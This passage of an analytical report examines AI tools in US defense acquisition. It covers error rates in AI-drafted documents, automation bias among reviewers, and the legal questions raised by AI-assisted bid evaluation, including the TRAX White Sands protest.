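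Two documents are too few to show that the tool had learned from earlier reviews, which is how Nangia and Wardwell interpret the rise from 80% to 86%. The tool missed exactly one comment each time. The team had also loaded reviewed documents, with the experts' annotations, into the tool's search collection, so the tool may have had access to some of the answers. The results also do not count false alarms. A tool that makes fifty comments may well match six of the experts' seven, but reviewers would also have to read the forty-four that match none of them.

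The Navy team also had the tool look for missing clauses in contract data. It found many clauses that applied, but its results had errors and gaps. For a contract that reimburses the company's costs and adds a fixed fee, it suggested the changes clause for fixed-price contracts, "or the appropriate" one. A specialist would still have needed to look up the right clause. The data also did not include attachments, so a clause that seemed to be missing could have been in one of them.

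In *AI Acquisition Assistant*, Tradewinds, a Defense Department program for buying AI, experimented with a retrieval chatbot built on the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook, and its defense supplement, the DFARS. The chatbot did better on general questions about the rules than on questions about a particular situation, though Tradewinds gives no scores. This weakness matters because contract specialists mostly need to know how a rule applies to the purchase in front of them.

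The government is also overhauling the FAR and DFARS in two phases and has already issued "model deviation text" for both, an official told Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026). Agencies can use this text before the formal regulation changes, so a tool's collection may contain two official versions of the same rule, like the two editions of the approval guide.

### What reviewers miss

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, often because it saves effort. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, distinguishes two kinds of error that can result. A person may accept something the machine got wrong, such as the $500,000 limit, or may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as a package with no plan for inspecting the contractor's work. Citations don't help a reviewer notice a missing plan,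 because they can only be attached to text that is there.

Better tools can make the bias worse. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) draws on earlier work by Zerilli and others to argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Pfaff is writing about command in battle, where nobody can look up the right answer. Contracting staff are in an easier position because they often can look it up, but someone who has found nothing wrong in thirty drafts may not check the next one carefully.

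*Keeping Humans in Command* (Roe and Turnipseed, 2026) predicts that acquisition officials will defer to AI, especially when they are short of time. This is plausible for an Army workforce that has lost an eighth of its staff, but it is not an experimental result.

Some evidence points the other way. Hedgepeth and Tagatac (2023), in *Assessing DoD Confidence and Bias in AI/LLM Authored Evaluation Factors*, asked defense acquisition staff to rate criteria for judging bids. The experiment separately varied whether a person or ChatGPT wrote the criteria and which of the two participants were told was the author. Participants had less confidence in the criteria ChatGPT wrote and were slightly biased against text they believed was AI-written. Only 13 people were told the author was human and 11 that it was AI, so the results are only suggestive.

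*Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites similar experiments in which evaluators preferred identical academic texts when they were labeled as written by a human. The Army's rule that staff must label AI-assisted documents could therefore make readers more suspicious. But readers who dislike a text won't necessarily find its mistakes, and Hedgepeth and Tagatac measured confidence, not how many errors people caught.

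Users may learn with experience how far to trust a tool. Lynch and Niss (2026), in *From Hype to Reality*, followed one US airman, who was not a programmer, for three months as he used language models for everyday tasks and to build a military app. They found large gaps between companies' demonstrations and what the models could do in practice, and recommend that users systematically adjust their trust to a tool's performance. A contract specialist could do this by recording the tool's mistakes on each type of document. One airman's experience can't show how well that would work for thousands of specialists.

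Checking is difficult even for experts with time to spare. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth expert rescore 48 of the legal answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, using written instructions. The new scores matched the originals 85% of the time. That level of disagreement makes it seem unlikely that a specialist with a deadline would catch nearly every error, although it doesn't measure how many errors the experts missed.

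In procurement disputes, people have submitted filings without catching the AI's mistakes. The law firm Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* counts at least twenty public decisions from 2025 that showed signs of careless or deliberate misuse of language models. This count doesn't give an error rate, because the number of filings that used AI without trouble is unknown.

### What could help them

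Shorter answers are an easy improvement. Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words per answer against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more opportunities for error and its readers more to verify. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes another approach, which accepts that hallucinations will happen and points the reader to unsupported claims and to facts the summary left out. A list of omissions could be especially useful for requirements packages.

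The Navy team tried flagging a model's uncertain answers. The model graded parts of an acquisition plan from A to F, and the software calculated how widely it spread its probability across the five grades. This measure, called perplexity, is 1 if all the probability is on one grade and 5 if it is spread evenly across all five. Reviewers can then check the uncertain grades first.

This directs attention to doubtful cases, but a model can be confidently wrong, and may well be when its only source is the 2021 approval guide. Nangia and Wardwell suggest that reviewers can save time by not rereading sections that the AI confidently grades as compliant. Reviewers would then miss any sections it wrongly graded that way, which would build automation bias into the procedure. If people also checked a random sample of the confident answers, they could estimate how often this happens.

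### How many errors get through?

Suppose a requirements package contains 200 factual statements, of which the tool gets 2% wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. The package starts with four errors and ends with 200 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.8. Over 1,000 packages, 800 errors remain. If they occur independently, about 55% of packages contain at least one. The figures are invented, and the table shows what happens when they change:

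| Statements | Wrong in the draft | Caught by the reviewer | Left per package | Left in 1,000 packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 80% | 0.8 | 800 |
| 100 | 2% | 80% | 0.4 | 400 |
| 200 | 1% | 80% | 0.4 | 400 |
| 200 | 2% | 90% | 0.4 | 400 |
| 200 | 2% | 60% | 1.6 | 1,600 |
| 200 | 1% | 60% | 0.8 | 800 |

Halving the length of the package reduces the number of missed errors as much as halving the tool's error rate. Raising the reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 90% has the same effect, because it halves the share of errors missed. The last row shows why Pfaff's argument matters. If a tool becomes twice as accurate but the reviewer relaxes enough to catch only 60% of errors instead of 80%, just as many get through as before.

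The choice of tool probably matters most at first. Average rates of unsupported claims ranged from 1.2% to 17.9% in the systems that Das and colleagues compared. In 200 statements, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would miss about 0.5 at the lowest rate and 7 at the highest. Once an office has a good tool, the reviewer's catch rate becomes more important, but it is also the figure with the least evidence.

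An average catch rate can also hide which type of error reviewers miss. Suppose the four errors are one invented source, two unsupported claims and one outdated source, and the reviewer catches 100%, 90% and 40% of them, in that order. The average is still 80%, but outdated sources make up three quarters of the errors that remain (0.6 of 0.8), compared with a quarter in the draft. A second reviewer who checks the package against the same outdated guide won't catch them either.

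Time also limits the share of errors a reviewer catches. At two minutes per statement, checking all 200 takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. A reviewer with two hours can check 60, and if she picks them at random, she will find at most 30% of the errors on average. She would do better to start with prices, deadlines, approval limits and required clauses, where mistakes do the most harm.

### Staff make mistakes too

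The best counterargument is that people also make mistakes. Formal reviewers had twelve comments on the two staff-written justifications in the Navy trial. Not every comment points out an error, but the documents were evidently unfinished.

*Augmented Acquisition* (Haroun, 2026) gives more examples, from a test with an Air Force contracting squadron at Incirlik Air Base in Türkiye. Haroun runs Eudia, the company that tested and sells the software, so he has a financial interest in the results. The software reviews documents that staff have written, and it found missing clauses, wrong citations and a justification that mentioned market research without identifying the report. Haroun reports fewer errors after about five months, but he doesn't give error rates or say how many false alarms the software raised or how many problems it missed.

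In Haroun's interviews, acquisition staff worried that contracting officers would get used to accepting AI text uncritically. Eudia's approach addresses that worry, but its disadvantage is that staff still have to do the writing.

The comparison could be close, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose staff working alone get six of a package's 200 statements wrong (3%). A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would leave an average of 1.2. If an AI draft had four errors, the same reviewer would leave 0.8, but fluent AI text might lower the catch rate to 70%, which would also leave 1.2. Staff could instead write the package and have AI check it before the human review. If AI caught half of the six errors, the reviewer would leave 0.6, or 1.2 if relying on the AI lowered the reviewer's catch rate to 60%.

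A trial could settle the matter by comparing three arrangements on similar packages: staff working alone, AI drafts reviewed by staff, and staff drafts reviewed by AI and then by a person. Like a good test of LIGER, it would need blind scoring and timing of all the work. An arrangement that leaves a few extra trivial errors might still be worth using if it saves days of work.

Such a trial would need roughly 100 packages in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference between 1.2 and 0.8 errors per package, assuming that errors occur independently. The Army could manage that, because one of its contracting centers handles nearly 14,000 contract actions a year.

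## May AI help choose who wins a contract?

US procurement law lets officials use AI when they evaluate bids, but an official must choose the winner and the agency must be able to explain the choice. It is unsettled how much AI help is too much. No federal acquisition rule specifically covers AI in evaluations, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*. No bid protest on the question had reached a decision on the merits by July 2026 (Timm, 2026, *Disclosure for thee but not for me*). A lawsuit over an Army contract at White Sands Missile Range could produce the first such decision.

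### Decisions reserved for officials

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) reserves "inherently governmental functions" for government staff because these tasks are so closely tied to the public interest that an agency may not hire a company to do them. In contracting, they include deciding what to buy, voting on a source selection board and awarding the contract. An agency may sometimes use outside experts to analyze the technical side of proposals, but those experts may not vote.

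This rule was written with contractors in mind, and it fits software badly. A contractor's employee who votes on a board has taken an official's place. But when an official copies a program's findings into her report and signs it, she has still cast the vote herself, so she has arguably obeyed the rule without doing any of the thinking. The rule is meant to leave discretion with people who answer to the public, and a signature alone doesn't do that. A sensible reading would treat the software like the outside expert, whose analysis counts only once an official has considered it. No court or GAO decision appears to have adopted or rejected this reading.

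FAR section 15.308 bears more directly on AI. Under it, the source selection authority, the official who picks the winner, may use reports prepared by others, but the decision must represent the official's own independent judgment, with the reasons in writing. This rule applies equally whether a colleague, a consultant or a language model drafted the reports.

In a large purchase, though, a source selection evaluation board, not the source selection authority, usually evaluates the proposals in detail. The board writes up each bidder's strengths and weaknesses, and the authority compares the bidders largely from that report. If a board member's AI tool invents a weakness and nobody notices, the authority's judgment can be independent but still rest on a false premise.

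### What the record has to show

GAO and the Court of Federal Claims review whether the agency's evaluation was reasonable and followed the solicitation's criteria, but they don't score the proposals again. They rely mostly on the agency's own records, so those records must explain the agency's judgments. GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026) notes that the documentation requirements are lighter for some orders under the federal supply schedules, which are contracts the government has negotiated in advance for many agencies to use.

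Agencies do lose protests over poorly documented evaluations. Perry (2026), in *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*, reports that the Court of Federal Claims halted an Army order on 9 January 2026 because the technical evaluation explained too little for a judge to review it. On 27 January, GAO upheld two companies' protests against the Defense Intelligence Agency because its technical evaluation was poorly documented and lacked support in the record. AI was not the reason for either decision, but PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that the first successful protest over AI will probably succeed because of poor documentation too. A model can produce polished findings in seconds, but those findings won't show why an official agreed with them.

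It is also unclear whether the prompts and the model's raw output belong in the record. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) predicts disputes when agencies fail to keep them. The Army is better placed than most agencies because its 2025 records memo requires the owners of AI systems to capture both. But a log helps a losing bidder only if the Army includes it in the documents it hands over. An evaluator who uses an unapproved chatbot, a practice known as shadow AI, leaves no official log.

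### Is bid evaluation "high-impact"?

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets stricter rules for AI when more depends on its output. Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a use is high-impact if the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A decision can have more than one principal basis, and a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it. What matters is how much the officials rely on the output. For a bid to maintain an Army battalion's generators, the line might run like this:

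| What the AI does | When its output could be a principal basis |
|---|---|
| Checks the bid for required forms | An official rejects the bid because of the check |
| Summarizes the repair plan | Evaluators rate the plan without reading it |
| Drafts strengths and weaknesses | The board adopts them and the selecting official relies on them |
| Ranks the bids | The selecting official follows the ranking |

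The second condition is that a high-impact decision must affect something on OMB's list, which includes civil rights, health, critical infrastructure, and a person's or company's access to credit, employment "and other programs". The list doesn't mention government contracts. Bid evaluation is also missing from the fifteen categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, though OMB says those aren't exhaustive. Timm thinks there is "no doubt" that evaluating bids with generative AI qualifies, since a company can lose the contract because of a wrongly assigned weakness. That seems right given the policy's purpose, but the wording leaves an agency room to disagree.

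If a use is high-impact, the agency must test it under realistic conditions before deployment and write an impact assessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must examine the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer the people affected a human review and an appeal. The protest system might satisfy the last requirement for bidders, because OMB lets agencies adapt an appeals process they already have.

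Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if that officer certifies them.

The minimum practices in OMB's memo apply to the Army, because the memo's definition of an agency includes the military departments. Timm writes that OMB's memos exempt the Defense Department, but the text excuses it from publishing an inventory of its AI uses and from writing a public AI strategy, not from the minimum practices. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the practices, and the memo doesn't cover national security systems. A tool for judging bids on generator maintenance is unlikely to be such a system, since the legal definition leaves out routine administrative and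 business software.

So the Army would have to test and monitor a high-impact evaluation tool, but it wouldn't have to put it on a public list. The obvious candidate for a high-impact tool is FAST TRACK, the Army program that compares proposals with the solicitation and drafts findings, though the Army does not appear to have said publicly whether it regards the program as high-impact. DORA, which helps check whether a company is fit for a contract, probably falls outside the rules because it is robotic process automation, which OMB's definition of AI excludes.

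A losing bidder can't win a protest simply by showing that an agency ignored the memo. OMB states in a footnote that the memo governs agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public. A bidder could still cite a skipped test as evidence of a careless evaluation.

### Few agencies use the label

David Timm, who litigates bid protests for contractors at the law firm Burr & Forman, reviewed the AI inventories that civilian agencies published in 2026. He found more than 50 uses of generative AI or similar technology in procurement or administrative work. Agencies had labeled only one high-impact, a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) system for deciding claims and other financial matters.

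Agencies may have labeled the other 50 or so correctly. The count covers administrative functions as well as procurement, and a program that drafts a solicitation does not judge anyone's bid. But some entries do sound like evaluation, such as one from the Department of Health and Human Services for "assisting reviews and co-drafting technical evaluation documents". According to Timm, the VA's procurement tools had no independent review, continuing monitoring or operator training, all of which the high-impact label would have required.

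He also relies on inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. In June 2026 the VA's inspector general criticized the department for not treating its chatbot, VA GPT, as high-impact, and rejected VA leaders' comparison of the chatbot to a search engine as flawed. That report was about clinical use, where a wrong answer can injure a patient, so it supports Timm's point about procurement only by analogy. In May the Department of Agriculture's inspector general had found weak controls on approved AI uses and warned of a growing risk of shadow AI.

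No agency appears to have replied to Timm in public. The search-engine comparison is the closest thing to an official defense, but it fits bid evaluation poorly because a search engine doesn't label a company's staffing plan weak. A better argument would be that AI output isn't a principal basis for any decision if evaluators read every proposal themselves and use AI only to find passages or tidy their own prose. An inventory can't show whether evaluators work that way.

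### The White Sands contract

White Sands, in New Mexico, is the Defense Department's largest open-air test range on land. On 23 May 2025 the Army asked for bids to provide engineering support there for up to five and a half years. Three companies submitted proposals on time. The Army chose Southwest Range Services, a joint venture that already held the contract, over TRAX International of Las Vegas. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) sets out how the Army had judged the two:

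| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mission capability | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Its management and staffing part | Outstanding: 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | Outstanding: 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Its continuity of operations part | Good: 2 strengths, 1 weakness | Outstanding: 3 significant strengths |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
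| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Evaluated cost | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

Mission capability was the most important non-cost factor, and within it management and staffing counted for significantly more than continuity. The source selection authority judged Southwest Range's proposal technically superior and worth paying $29.4 million more than TRAX's price, a difference of about 7%.

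TRAX protested to GAO, arguing among other things that Southwest Range would end up testing products made by its own affiliates and that the Army had underrated TRAX's past work. It also objected to the one weakness the evaluators had assigned it. They had written that TRAX planned to realign the existing workforce by mirroring the range's organizational structure. TRAX replied that it had mentioned mirroring only once in its proposal, in a different section, and had described no such plan in the part on realignment. The Army conceded that it had "errantly assigned" the weakness.

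GAO nevertheless denied the protest on 14 May 2026. A protester has to show competitive prejudice, meaning that without the agency's error it would have had a substantial chance of winning. GAO found that the source selection authority had mentioned the weakness when he listed the findings on each bidder, but not when he explained why Southwest Range's proposal was better, where he discussed that company's strengths. The weakness also belonged to the less important part of mission capability. GAO concluded that the error was harmless because the decision hadn't relied on the weakness.

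Given the Army's findings, the reasoning is fairly strong. Without the weakness, TRAX would still have had two strengths for continuity against the other bidder's three significant strengths, and it would still have been behind on management and staffing. But an official who has just read that only one bidder has a weakness may give it some weight without writing that down, and GAO can review only what he wrote.

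In late July TRAX sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which doesn't have to follow GAO's decision. The company wants the Army to reevaluate the proposals and choose again. In its complaint, TRAX alleges that the weakness was "a classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board checked, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*. It also alleges that AI hallucinated more than once and made its bid look worse than its rival's. The Army declined to comment, and GAO's decision doesn't mention AI.

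TRAX also makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on the single weakness. The Army said that the source selection authority had not used AI, but TRAX says the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board had. TRAX also says the authority simply adopted the board's findings. The record therefore doesn't show whether a person or a program identified Southwest Range's strengths, and TRAX argues that a court owes deference to officials' judgment but not to an algorithm's output. If the court agrees, every finding in the comparison is open to question, and the harmless-error reasoning fails because it assumes that the rest of the evaluation was sound.

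There are reasons to doubt that AI was responsible. The word "mirroring" appeared elsewhere in TRAX's proposal. A language model could have taken it out of context, but so could a tired evaluator reading three long proposals. GAO also examined three of Southwest Range's five significant strengths and found support for each in the proposals. For example, TRAX had argued that Southwest Range promised to keep only 97% of the current staff, though the Army had credited it with 100%. The 97% was what Southwest Range had achieved at the start of its previous contract, so the Army's finding was correct even if AI drafted it.

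The price premium isn't suspicious in itself either. Bloomberg Government's *TRAX Cleared to Perform $780 Million Army Test Center Contract* (2026) reports on a GAO decision, released in February 2026, in which the same companies had opposite roles. GAO upheld the Army's choice of TRAX at $780 million over Southwest Range at $725 million for a contract for three Army test centers. The Army accepted the 7.6% premium because TRAX was stronger on management.

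No ruling or later filing in the White Sands case appears to have become public by early December 2026. David Smalley, who works for the defense AI company Seekr, argues that a victory for TRAX could cast doubt on other awards in which agencies used AI to research, evaluate or summarize proposals (Smalley (2026), in *Evaluating contract bids with AI?*). That would depend on the court's reasons, because it could order a new evaluation on the basis that the Army's record is inadequate, without ruling on AI.

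### Salient CRGT's abandoned claim

Salient CRGT had made a similar accusation before TRAX did. It had bid to run cloud services for the government's background investigation system and lost to Omni Fed. It protested that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had improperly relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. The agency answered that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids. Salient's next submission didn't respond to this, so on 5 January 2026 GAO treated the claim as abandoned and dismissed it. GAO did not decide whether the agency had used AI, or whether doing so would have been wrong.

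Timm attributes the retreat to a lack of evidence, which is plausible, though GAO's decision gives only the procedural reason. Salient would probably have lost even if it had proved that AI caused every error it complained of. Its price was $550 million and Omni's was $472 million. Omni had the highest rating on all three quality factors, while Salient had the lowest on two of them. GAO considered that if both low ratings were raised to the maximum, Salient would match Omni on quality but still cost about $78 million more. The agency had already declined to pay extra for another bidder in that position.

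### What a protester has to prove

To win a protest, a company has to show that the agency made a significant error and that the error mattered, but it doesn't have to prove that AI was involved. A weakness based on something the proposal doesn't contain is an error whether a person or AI wrote it. TRAX got the Army to concede such an error, and GAO didn't record TRAX saying anything about AI.

The second part is usually harder to satisfy. GAO looks for a substantial chance that the protester would have won, and the Court of Federal Claims uses similar wording. In an October 2026 case against the Air Force, the court found "a greater than an insubstantial chance" that the protester could win a contract, according to Law360's *Air Force Must Redo Price Analysis In Construction Contract*. A protester can satisfy both parts and still get nothing. Bloomberg Government's *Solute's $103 Million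 Navy Award Stands Despite Evaluation Flaw* (2026) describes how Noblis proved in March that the Navy had wrongly credited a competitor with its parent company's record. The $103 million award stood because Noblis hadn't specifically asked for an injunction.

Proof of AI use could still change a case. One invented weakness may be harmless, but if a protester can show that the same unchecked tool produced the whole report, the other findings become doubtful too. That evidence would also support an argument that the selecting official never exercised independent judgment. If the agency threw away the tool's output, the protester can also argue that the record is incomplete.

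That proof is hard to get when the agency hasn't disclosed anything. A losing company first sees the evaluation in a debriefing, where the agency explains its decision. National Law Review suggests looking for signs of AI, such as repetitive wording, misdescribed features of the proposal, or criticisms unrelated to the solicitation. These signs can help a company find errors, but they are poor evidence that AI made them, because government evaluators were writing repetitive phrases such as "lack sufficient detail" long before language models existed.

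Tribunals have had an easier time catching contractors who misuse AI. Burr & Forman counts 31 filings in 2025 procurement disputes with signs of AI misuse, 23 of them at GAO. Software that claims to detect AI writing is unreliable, so the tribunals mostly looked for citations to legal decisions that don't exist. An evaluation of a generator repair plan wouldn't normally cite legal decisions, so protesters would lack the best clue that AI wrote it. They can't count on an admission either, since litigants admitted using a language model in only three of the 2025 cases.

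Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much the court will help. Ira Rushing of the law firm Tully Rinckey told Federal News Network that agencies now have to prove that a person meaningfully reviewed the AI's work. He also said that if TRAX's suit survives a motion to dismiss, discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, could reveal how the Army used AI. This view is optimistic, because the burden of proof is on the protester, and in bid protests the court normally works from the agency's record and adds to it sparingly. But Rushing is right that a badly documented review looks arbitrary, as the Army found out in January. The most valuable ruling for TRAX before the final one might be an order requiring the Army to say whether its board used AI.

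### Telling bidders in advance

Disclosing AI use in the solicitation would avoid much of this guesswork. Timm found only a handful of solicitations that warn bidders about possible AI evaluation, all from the Defense Department. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* also reports that the department has disclosed AI assistance in several solicitations. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes one from US Special Operations Command. The command may use AI to summarize proposals, check whether they comply with the requirements and highlight "areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk". It promises that government staff will make all final judgments and that it will not delegate decisions to a tool.

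This is more than most agencies tell bidders, but the same solicitation says the tool's reports are not saved. A company that suspects a false weakness therefore has no report to compare with the evaluators' final version. The command may have good security reasons for not keeping bidders' data in an AI system, but it could save each report in the ordinary contract file, which already holds the proposals.

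Probably no rule requires such a warning. Timm reads OMB's memos as obliging civilian agencies to announce high-impact uses in their solicitations. But the memo on contracts, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers agencies that are buying AI, not an office that is buying generator maintenance and wants to use AI to read the bids. The memo does tell agencies to consider when contractors should disclose AI they use to perform the work, and in June 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed detailed disclosure rules for contractors. Timm complains that the proposal has no matching duty for the government.

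Bidders may benefit from volunteering their plans to use AI. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration paid a 15% premium to a company that planned, among other things, to keep documents up to date with Google's Gemini. A competitor objected that the evaluation criteria hadn't mentioned AI, but GAO found the planned use of AI sufficiently connected to the criteria.

Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, expects bidders to press agencies on whether AI will only check compliance or will help judge quality. He doubts they'll learn much. The distinction is useful, but a compliance check can be just as decisive as a quality rating. If a tool misses a form in an appendix and an official rejects the bid as a result, the agency won't judge the bid's quality at all.

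### Is the help worth having?

One argument for using AI is that evaluators have a lot to read. Eleven companies bid in the competition that Salient lost, and each proposal in a large competition can run to hundreds of pages. Long evaluations also delay equipment and services that soldiers are waiting for. OMB wants agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI and keep precautions proportionate to the risk. By that standard, it would be odd to forbid a tool that finds every mention of repair times in eleven bids.

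Human evaluation is also easy to improve on in some respects. Evaluators get tired, and they may judge the last proposal differently from the first. Software can check every bid against the same questions. It could also check the evaluators' own work, a use of AI that TRAX's case supports even though it counts against another. If each weakness had to cite a page of the proposal, software could compare the two and flag a mismatch. That might well have caught the mirroring error at White Sands before it reached the source selection authority.

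The main objection is that the tools draft the strengths and weaknesses assigned to each proposal. Burr & Forman argues that these are essentially the whole basis for the award in a competition that weighs quality against price. Evaluators can correct the draft, but people often miss errors in fluent AI text, and they are especially unlikely to notice a strength that the tool left out.

Procurement law also requires an agency to give two bidders the same credit for nearly identical features. A language model may list a 24-hour repair promise as a strength in one proposal but miss it in another because the second company put it in a table. National Law Review already advises contractors to write in a clear, highly structured way in case a machine summarizes their bids. That is sensible advice, but companies that know how to write for the software could gain an advantage unrelated to how well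 they repair generators. An agency can test for unequal treatment by giving the tool the same promise in several formats, or the same proposal under different company names, and checking whether the findings change.

The order of work matters here too, as it does with requirements packages. Evaluators may never form their own view if the AI drafts first. The agency can defend the result much more easily in a protest if evaluators write their findings before the AI checks them, because the record then contains reasoning they did without the AI. But this saves far less time, since someone still has to read all the bids.
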